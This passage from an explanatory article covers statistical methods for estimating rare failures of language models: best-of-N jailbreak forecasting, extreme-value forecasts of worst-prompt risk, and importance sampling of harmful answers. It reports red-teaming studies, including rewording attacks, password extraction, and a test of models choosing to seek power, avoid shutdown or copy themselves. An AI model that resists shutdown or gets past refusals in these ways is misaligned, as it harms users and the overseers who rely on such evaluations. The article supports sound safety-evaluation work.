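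Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That may be enough when failure rates are several percent, but a prompt with no failures in 50 answers could still have a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The test was also limited by its small number of prompts. Each category's 500 answers at temperature 0 came from only five prompts, and answers at that setting mostly repeat each other. For the comparison across temperatures, Broadwater accounted for the similarity between answers to the same prompt by resampling whole prompts to compute confidence intervals.

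### Forecasting success from the spread of failure rates

Repeats also make it possible to forecast how many prompts will fail over a longer series of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a beta-binomial method they call SABER. Call a prompt *unbroken* if none of the attempts on it has succeeded so far. A prompt with failure rate p is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of unbroken prompts:

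S(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N · p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) dp / B(a, b) = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to 1. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, the result is

S(N) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

The first bracket does not depend on N, and for large N the second is close to N^(−a), so the share of unbroken prompts falls as a power of the number of attempts. This happens because the prompts still unbroken after N attempts are mainly those with failure rates below about 1/N, and a determines how many prompts have rates that low. With a = 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share.

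This decline is much slower than with a single shared failure rate. If the mean rate is 1% and a is 0.3, about 36% of prompts fail within 100 attempts, compared with 1% for model A and 63% for model B. The same power law appears in earlier studies of how often language models solve problems over repeated attempts, including *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

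To estimate a and b, the tester sends each prompt n times and counts its failures. If prompt i fails kᵢ times, the probability of that count is proportional to

B(kᵢ + a, n − kᵢ + b) / B(a, b)

The estimates are the values of a and b that make the product over all prompts as large as possible. The method needs more than one answer per prompt, because with only one the product depends only on the mean a/(a + b), and models A and B would look identical. It also needs the count for each prompt, which published results often omit. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting records of individual attempts and results at several numbers of attempts.

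Feng and colleagues found that the forecast usually works best when it starts from the success rate already observed within n attempts. This *anchored estimator* is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a

Suppose that 40% of prompts fail at least once within 100 attempts and the fitted a is 0.3. The unbroken share is then 60%, and going from 100 to 10,000 attempts multiplies it by (1/100)^0.3, or about 0.25. That leaves about 15% of prompts unbroken, so the forecast is that 85% fail at least once within 10,000 attempts. Extrapolating this far makes the forecast quite sensitive to error in a. If the standard error of a were 0.03, the 95% interval for the forecast would run from about 80% to 89%, before allowing for any error in the 40%.

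### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench in all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders. They made 10,000 attempts on each request in every combination to establish the true success rates. They then tested the forecasting method by using only 100 of those attempts per request to predict success within 1,000 attempts.

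SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that puts each request's observed failure rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. The simpler method treats any request with no observed failures as one that will never fail. But a request with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials, and a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. In the hardest case for SABER, the true success rate was 88.6%, compared with forecasts of 82.5% from SABER and 67.0% from the simpler method.

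Another common forecasting method plots success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, who had already used a beta-binomial model for such forecasts, point out several flaws in the straight-line method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). The points all come from the same trials, so they are not independent, and they are not equally precise. The plot may also become straight only at far more attempts than the test included.

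SABER was tested under conditions that suit it. Failures were common, with 72% to 100% of requests failing within 1,000 attempts, and the forecast extended the data only tenfold. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a check of fit to a Beta distribution, one was marginal and two failed. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work.

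Using a Beta distribution also means assuming that every prompt eventually fails, so the forecast always approaches 100%. If an agent has hard limits, such as a filter that blocks some requests without exception, the true curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the model with an extra parameter for the share of requests that never fail. That share is hard to estimate because a test of ordinary length cannot easily distinguish a failure rate of zero from a very low one.

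The best division of trials for a forecast is between the two extremes. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely with about ten trials on each of 1,000 prompts. The division mattered little on the real data. With about 8,000 trials, the mean error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 trials each and 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 trials each.

The number of trials can also vary between prompts. Kazdan and colleagues derive an ideal allocation for one simple estimator, in which the number of trials for a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)), where p is the prompt's failure rate per attempt and N is the number of attempts being forecast. The allocation is largest when p is about 1/(2N), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts should concentrate trials on prompts that fail about once in 2,000 attempts. More trials on prompts that fail often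 add little, because those prompts will almost certainly fail within 1,000 attempts.

The tester does not know the failure rates beforehand, so the practical version keeps running more trials on the prompts that have failed least often so far. In simulations, this did much better than equal allocation when a few prompts rarely failed and the rest failed often. Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly isolate the benefit on real data.

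Adaptive allocation can leave many prompts untested in a short test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tried one such method on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. After an average of two trials per prompt, the method had not sampled 49% of the prompts, so the estimates for those prompts came entirely from the prior.

### When no prompt fails

The forecast is uninformative when no prompt fails in n trials, which is the case that matters most for a strong refusal. Each prompt then contributes B(a, b + n)/B(a, b) to the product. This is the probability of n clean trials, and it rises towards 1 as a approaches zero. The best fit is therefore a = 0, which sets every prompt's failure rate to zero. The anchored estimator then gives a success rate of 0% for any number of attempts, whether the test had ten trials per prompt or ten thousand.

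A clean-run bound still works. Suppose all 159 requests had come through 100 trials each without a failure. Those 15,900 trials limit the average failure rate over the requests to about 0.019% at 95% confidence. For a given average, the share of requests that fail within 1,000 attempts is largest when all the rates are equal, so the upper bound on that share is

1 − 0.05^(1,000/15,900) = 17%

The same data would give a forecast of 0% and an upper bound of 17%. For any single request, 100 trials without a failure only put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and a request that failed 3% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 attempts.

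A handful of failures does not make the forecast much more reliable, because the estimate of a depends heavily on whether two of them fell on the same prompt. A tester could add a prior for a and b to stabilize the fit, but with so few failures the prior would largely determine the forecast.

### How much rewording matters

All these calculations treat a prompt as a fixed string of words, but Angell and colleagues found in their rewording experiment that harmless changes of wording shifted failure rates by orders of magnitude. In one extreme case, they estimated that Phi-4 would help a user belittle someone over their gender about five times in a trillion with the original wording, and 0.15% of the time with the worst of 25 rewrites. They could not confirm the first figure by direct sampling, but they checked the general pattern by sampling 100 answers to each wording for 100 of the requests.

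| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The second column shows the version that earlier estimates ranked worst of 25, so a user who rephrased a request once at random would usually see a smaller change. An attacker who can try 25 wordings has a better chance of finding a large change, and needs no special skill to write them.

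A long run of refusals on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the agent will refuse the same request when it is reworded. If the claim concerns ordinary users, the tester can draw a new rewording for each trial, and a run without failures then bounds the average failure rate over rewordings. If the claim concerns an attacker who looks for the weakest wording, each version needs its own bound. For 100 requests in 26 versions each, bounding every version's failure rate at 0.1% with 95% joint confidence would take about 10,850 trials per version without a failure, or 28 million in all. Those bounds would not cover any wording outside the 26 tested for each request.

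## Forecasting the worst prompt with extreme-value theory

No test includes every prompt that users will send. Suppose a tester measures the failure rates of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from an assistant's traffic, and users then send a million more. The chance that the riskiest prompt is among the 1,000 is about 0.1%. By the clean-run formula, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of prompts are riskier than the worst one tested, but that still allows about 3,000 riskier prompts in the next million. The formula also doesn't limit how much riskier they could be.

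A tester could search for the worst prompt directly, as automated attack programs do. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search shifts towards prompts that succeed, so it finds severe failures without showing how likely they are in ordinary use. It can also miss the worst prompt.

The alternative is to extrapolate from the tested prompts. If failure rates rise in a regular pattern from the top 1% of those prompts to the top 0.1%, a tester can extend the pattern to estimate the failure rate of the worst prompt in a million. Anthropic compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the trend to predict how cold it is further down. Unlike the beta-binomial forecast, which predicts how many of the tested prompts will fail over more attempts, this method predicts the failure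 rates of untested prompts.

### The Gumbel tail

*Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three families of distribution. The Fréchet family covers quantities whose largest values can be far greater than the rest, and the Weibull family covers many quantities with a fixed upper limit. The *Gumbel* family lies between them and covers many familiar cases, including the normal and exponential distributions.

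In the simplest Gumbel case, each equal increase in score divides the share of prompts above that score by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 scores above 5 and one in 1,000 scores above 6, then about one in 10,000 scores above 7. On a graph of the logarithm of the share against the score, the tail is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to language models in 2025. The tester first estimates the failure rate p of each prompt in the test, then converts it to a score:

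ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Failure rates need this conversion because they can differ by many orders of magnitude but can never exceed 1. The inner logarithm spreads out the small rates, and the outer one removes the upper limit, so any point on the extended line corresponds to a valid probability. Failure rates of 0.0001%, 0.01% and 50% have scores of −2.63, −2.22 and 0.37, respectively. A prompt with an estimated rate of zero has no finite score, so the tester needs non-zero estimates for at least the ten riskiest prompts.

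The tester then ranks the prompts and keeps the ten highest scores. In a test of m prompts, about i/(m + 1) of all prompts should score above the i-th highest. With 1,000 prompts, that is about one in 1,000 for the top score and one in 100 for the tenth. Ordinary least squares fits a line to the ten points:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, whose logarithm is −ln n, so

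−ln n = a · Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The Anthropic paper prints the last line with ln n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version, with a plus sign. In the worked example below, the printed formula gives 99%, while the correct one gives 0.2%.

Reversing the conversion gives the forecast failure rate:

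−ln p = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is less than 1.

Suppose the one-in-100 prompt in a test has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a rate of 10⁻⁴. Two points define a line, although the real method uses ten. Between these two points, −ln p, where p is the failure rate, falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that it falls by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer.

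| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

A test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no failures. The worst of those prompts would just meet the email assistant's target of 0.01%, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 170 times that target.

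### Worst prompt, share of prompts and total risk

The same line can be used to forecast several quantities. One is the *worst-prompt risk*, the highest failure rate among n prompts, which is forecast by Q(n). It matters most when an attacker can find that prompt and keep using it. In the example, an attacker who found a prompt with a 1.7% failure rate and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of at least one failure.

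A developer may instead want to know what share of prompts have a failure rate above some threshold. The tester sets the forecast rate equal to the threshold and solves for n, and the share is 1/n. In the example, about one prompt in 51,000 would have a failure rate above 1%.

The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when users send n different prompts once each. It follows from the formula for attempts with unequal failure rates. The researchers simulate it by drawing prompts at random, using measured rates for ordinary prompts and forecast rates for those too rare to appear in the test. Low failure rates can add up to a substantial risk over many prompts. In the example, the worst of 100,000 prompts has a forecast failure rate of only 1.7%, but the chance of at least one failure among them would be roughly 12%.

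### Results on models from 2024

Anthropic tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The prompts asked for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers removed those that contained a key word from the answer. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

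They also compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts and uses that curve to estimate the extremes. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
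| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method does better than the log-normal fit because it uses only the riskiest prompts, while ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of the log-normal's bell curve. Its worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates, the more dangerous error for safety, made up 34% of its forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

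An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is surprisingly large for a method that is within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But some of the true rates were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, where even a very large relative error has no practical importance.

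Larger tests reduced the average error in forecasts of the worst of 10,000 prompts, from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.29 with 1,000. The log-normal fit's error barely fell, from 2.10 to 2.03. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Another experiment covered choices an agent might make. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They tried to forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that option under any system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where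 no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. In one experiment, the tester could generate more attack prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. In 63% of cases, the forecasts were right about which option would find the riskier prompt. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts' accuracy was 79%.

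### From one fixed sentence to any harmful answer

Most of the "failure rates" in the substance experiments were the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. For each substance, the researchers chose a short sentence containing harmful information and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model, which makes it practical for 100,000 prompts. The same information can appear in many other sentences, so the true probability of a harmful answer may be far higher. To forecast the share of prompts above a threshold, they used the probability of one key word given the start of the sentence. That probability is higher, but it is relevant only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

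These experiments therefore show that the extrapolation works for the probability of a fixed text, but not whether it works for harmful help in general. Anthropic ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts per substance, or 500 answers when failures were very rare. An answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. Worst-prompt forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest rate in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.

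The results are encouraging, but the task was easier than in the main experiment. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts, and a rate estimated from 100 answers is either zero or at least 1%, so failures had to be fairly common for the method to work. Even so, this took a million answers per substance. The researchers suggest dropping prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest to save samples, since only the top ten affect the line.

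Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with an estimate of how often a model gives any answer that a grader considers harmful, using importance sampling to keep the number of samples manageable. To test whether these rates could predict the risk from unseen prompts, they randomly split the 7,725 prompts from their rewording experiment into a test group (30%) and a group that stood in for deployment (70%).

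Their forecast does not use a Gumbel line. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts with a failure rate of at most τ. If new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher rate is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of the tested prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does too. The predictions were close to the results in the second group at several thresholds.

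The experiment mainly tested predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, because the random split put some rewordings of almost every request in each group. It therefore gives limited evidence about new requests. The formula also cannot predict a failure rate higher than the highest one in the test. If no tested prompt has a failure rate above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve Anthropic's forecasts, but they did not combine the two methods.

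### How forecasts go wrong

A line fitted to only ten points is uncertain, especially when extended far beyond them. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that, even when the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast covering about 20 times as many prompts as the test has a typical (root-mean-square) error in the score of about 3.2 divided by the steepness of the line. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst of 20,000 prompts is 0.4%, and an error of that size in either direction would put the true figure at 0.007% or 4.6%.

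They also found that the method tends to forecast too high when the tail is straight. If a tester extends the line a hundredfold, the average forecast matches the worst case expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as intended. This may partly explain why Anthropic saw more overestimates than underestimates. Placing the ten scores at slightly different ranks can remove the bias, but the random error remains.

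Anthropic's method does not provide a confidence interval, which the researchers leave to future work. A forecast below the target rate therefore cannot replace an upper confidence bound, especially since about a third of the worst-prompt forecasts were too low. A forecast well above the target does give the developer a reason to investigate before release.

The tail may also not follow a straight line. Extreme-value theory does not determine which of the three families applies, and Anthropic's argument for the Gumbel family is partly an analogy with the power laws that describe how models improve with more training. Even within that family, a straight line is only an approximation. For example, the tail of a normal distribution keeps getting steeper, so the line eventually forecasts too high. The forecast will be too low if the tail flattens.

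The most serious problem arises when some kinds of prompt are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, because the top ten scores describe only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum created such a case by telling a small model to keep a password secret and then trying to extract it. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecasts were much too low.

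Underestimates also occurred with real prompts. The same researchers took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast based on tests of 44 prompts was too low for at least one deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-case probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

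A test of 44 prompts is very small for this method, since its ten highest scores cover almost a quarter of the prompts rather than just the extreme tail. A larger test would probably have done better. But the results may also differ from Anthropic's because of the prompts. For each substance, Anthropic's prompts all came from one model following the same instructions, and real users are likely to send unusual kinds of prompt more often.

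All of Anthropic's experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, and the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They proved that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases. A tester therefore cannot rely on a general check that the test prompts resemble real traffic.

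Attackers who adapt cause a similar problem because the forecast treats each new prompt as an independent random draw. An attacker who learns from each refusal may reach a one-in-a-million prompt long before sending a million prompts. Anthropic limited its misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt.

The longest forecasts that Anthropic checked covered just under three orders of magnitude, from 100 test prompts to 90,000. The researchers argue that forecasting for billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Extending the line in the worked example from 1,000 prompts to a billion gives a worst-prompt failure rate of about 45%. But this extrapolation covers six orders of magnitude, and a small bend in the tail anywhere in that range would change the result.

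Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts ruined the models' ordinary answers. A gentler version, applied to the smallest Qwen3 model, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left nearly all ordinary answers normal. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for instance if the model leaks the password later in its answer. Testers should therefore also check the model with measurements not used in training.

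## Measuring very rare failures by importance sampling

An extreme-value forecast starts from the failure rates of individual prompts, and low rates are expensive to measure. If a prompt fails with probability p, then n direct trials produce np failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about

1/√(np)

A relative error of 10% requires np = 100, so the tester has to see about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, that takes ten million trials, the same figure Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, it takes 100 billion trials.

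A run with no failures needs fewer trials, about 300,000 to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵. But it doesn't estimate the rate itself, which a tester needs in order to compare two versions of a model or forecast the worst prompt in a million.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling can give that estimate from far fewer answers. The tester draws the answers from a *proposal model*, a version of the tested model altered to fail more often, and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

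Let P(y) be the probability that the tested model gives the answer y to a prompt. Let h(y) be the grader's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(y) · h(y)

Let Q(y) be the probability that the proposal model gives the same answer. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y)

The sum is now an average over answers from the proposal. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the *importance weight*. A failing answer that is 10,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model has a weight of 1/10,000. The tester draws n answers from the proposal, grades them, and computes

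p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ)

This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing answer that the tested model can produce.

How precise it is depends on how often the proposal fails and how much the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into these two parts. If the proposal fails at rate r, the squared relative error is

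(1 − r)/(rn) + V/(rn)

Here V is the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their mean. In the ideal case, all the weights are equal and V is zero. If the proposal fails 10% of the time, the squared relative error is then 9/n, so a 10% relative error takes 900 samples instead of ten million. About 90 of the 900 answers fail, each with a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 90 × 0.0001/900 = 10⁻⁵.

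The best proposal would produce only failing answers, in the same relative proportions as the tested model produces them. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact rate, but building such a proposal would require already knowing p. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that a badly chosen proposal can make the estimate less precise than direct sampling.

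### Unequal weights over long answers

The weight of a whole answer is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w(y) = Πₜ P(yₜ | earlier tokens) / Q(yₜ | earlier tokens)

Small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If every token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the tested model than under the proposal, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

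Testers often summarize the spread of the weights by an *effective sample size*:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 90 failures all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 90. If one of them has as much weight as the other 89 together, it drops to about 4, because half the estimate then depends on that one failure.

A simple model shows how quickly importance sampling becomes less reliable as the number of tokens grows. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratio typically differs by about 10% per token. Suppose also that the proposal fails 10% of the time and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵.

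| Length of answer | Effective share of the failures | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal case, equal weights | 100% | 900 |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 2,600 |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 148,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | 22 million |

At 1,000 tokens, importance sampling needs more than twice as many samples as direct sampling. An agent's episode can easily be longer than that.

One remedy is to use the proposal only for the first few tokens, which strongly affect whether a model refuses, and let the tested model finish the answer. After the switch every ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing. If the proposal differs from the tested model only in the first 20 tokens and still fails 10% of the time, the number of samples in this example falls to about 1,100, however long the answer is.

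In an agent's episode, the weight includes only the tokens the model writes. If a tool responds the same way to the same call, its output has the same probability under both models and cancels. Angell and colleagues propose the same calculation for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the tool, but leave it to future work. They also note that for a model that reasons before it answers, the weight has to include the reasoning, even if the grader reads only the answer. Long reasoning is therefore a problem for the method.

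### Failures the proposal never produces

*Under-coverage* occurs when the proposal gives some failing answers too little probability compared with the tested model. It can go unnoticed, whereas widely varying weights at least show that an estimate is unreliable.

Suppose the email assistant leaks a login code once in 100,000 attempts. Half of the leaks are replies that contain the code, and half are forwarded copies of the message that contained it. The tester's proposal leaks a code 10% of the time, but only ever in replies. Each leaking reply is 20,000 times as likely under the proposal, so it has a weight of 0.00005. In 900 samples the tester sees about 90 leaks and calculates

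p̂ = 90 × 0.00005/900 = 0.000005

This estimate is half the true rate. The weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is the full 90. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.000004 to 0.000006, which excludes the true rate. Repeating the test would give nearly the same result, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The result looks much the same if the proposal forwards the message once in a million samples. The estimate is now correct on average, but more than 99.9% of tests with 900 samples contain no forwarded message and still give about half the true rate. When a test does contain one, that answer has a weight of 5, and the estimate is more than 500 times too high.

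Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights cannot confirm that a proposal covers every type of failure, because the answers that would reveal a gap are missing from the sample. A tester can compare estimates from several proposals built in different ways. If the estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but even estimates that agree could all miss the same type of failure.

### Why the estimate is not an upper bound

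A run of direct trials with no failures gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate because it samples every failing answer at the rate the tested model produces it. An interval based on importance weights is not guaranteed to be valid, because it is calculated from the variation among the sampled answers, and failures that the proposal rarely produces may contribute nothing to that variation.

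A certified bound needs a limit on the weights that holds for every failing answer, including those nobody has seen. Suppose a tester could prove that no failing answer has a weight above M. Then

p = Σ Q(y) · w(y) · h(y) ≤ M · Σ Q(y) · h(y) = M · r

The tester could bound the proposal's failure rate r with ordinary trials, then multiply that bound by M to bound p. If M were 0.001, 3,000 samples from the proposal with no failures would bound r at 0.1% and p at one in a million. Direct sampling would take about three million trials to reach the same bound on p. But M = 0.001 means that every possible failing answer is at least 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as in direct sampling, and there is no general way to prove that about a language model.

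*Defensive mixing* guarantees a limit on the weights, though a loose one. The tester draws each sample from the tested model with probability λ and from the proposal otherwise. The combined probability of any answer is then at least λ · P(y), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 10% the limit is 10, which prevents extreme estimates but gives no useful upper bound on p. Failures that the proposal misses can appear only in the samples from the tested model, which make up about 90 of every 900. If none of those 90 shows a new type of failure, the missed types could still add up to a rate of 3.3%. Bounding them at 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 samples from the tested model, as many as an ordinary clean run needs.

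Importance sampling can, however, give a valid *lower* bound. The estimate is never negative, and its average over repeated tests is at most the true rate, even if the proposal misses some failures. By the same argument as for the gambler's stake in the sequential tests, at most 5% of tests can give an estimate 20 or more times the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound, provided that the tester chose the proposal before drawing the samples and that the grader is right. An estimate of more than 0.2% would show that the email assistant misses its target of 0.01%, though a very low estimate would not show that it meets the target.

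### First tests on single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the approach on a much simpler problem than refusal, using very small models with one, two or four layers. They drew random inputs from eight sources, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The models were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the inputs, and the proposal distributions were altered versions of the input distributions.

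They chose tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with about 4.3 billion samples per case. Each method could then call the model about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to produce the chosen token even once in most cases. Both of their importance-sampling methods were more accurate than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity or output scores. On the four-layer model, the better importance-sampling method had a typical (root-mean-square) error of a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the best constant guess.

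These errors are likely somewhat smaller than a tester would get in practice. Before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton rescaled its estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, and a tester facing an unknown failure rate would have no such data.

They also describe a case where importance sampling is useless. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, although it is easy to calculate how likely that output is. A model that misbehaved only when its input contained a secret password would pose a similar problem. Unless the search found the password, the estimate would be zero.

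### Harmful answers from small open models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to actual refusals, using the five small open models and the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. To make proposals, they adjusted each model's internal activity while it wrote so that it refused less. Three settings controlled the proposal: the strength of the adjustment, how much of the tested model's probabilities to mix in at each token, and when to switch to the tested model.

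A stronger adjustment produces more failures but moves the proposal further from the tested model, which makes the weights less equal. To find a good balance, the researchers sampled answers to 10% of the requests under randomly chosen settings, then picked the settings that gave the highest weighted probability to the harmful answers in that sample. For all five models, the chosen proposal had a lower error than proposals with the other strengths they tried.

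With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct trials would have a 95% chance of showing no failures. The reduction is far smaller than the thousandfold reduction an ideal proposal would give at 10⁻⁴. This is partly because many of the requests produce failures more often than that, which leaves less room for a reduction, and unequal weights probably explain much of the remaining gap.

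The researchers also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts when answering harmless questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

The comparison with direct sampling excluded requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it supports the method only down to rates of roughly 10⁻⁴, not at much lower rates such as the estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4. For the same request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, while one rewording had an estimated failure rate of 14%. The true rate could be tiny, or the proposal could have missed the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used a single proposal per model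 for all requests, so it may work poorly for some of them.

Their mixing does not usefully limit the weights either, because it works token by token. If half of each token's probability comes from the tested model, each token's ratio is at most 2, but the limit on the product over 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The mixing does ensure that the proposal can produce every answer the tested model can.

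### Events as rare as one in a billion

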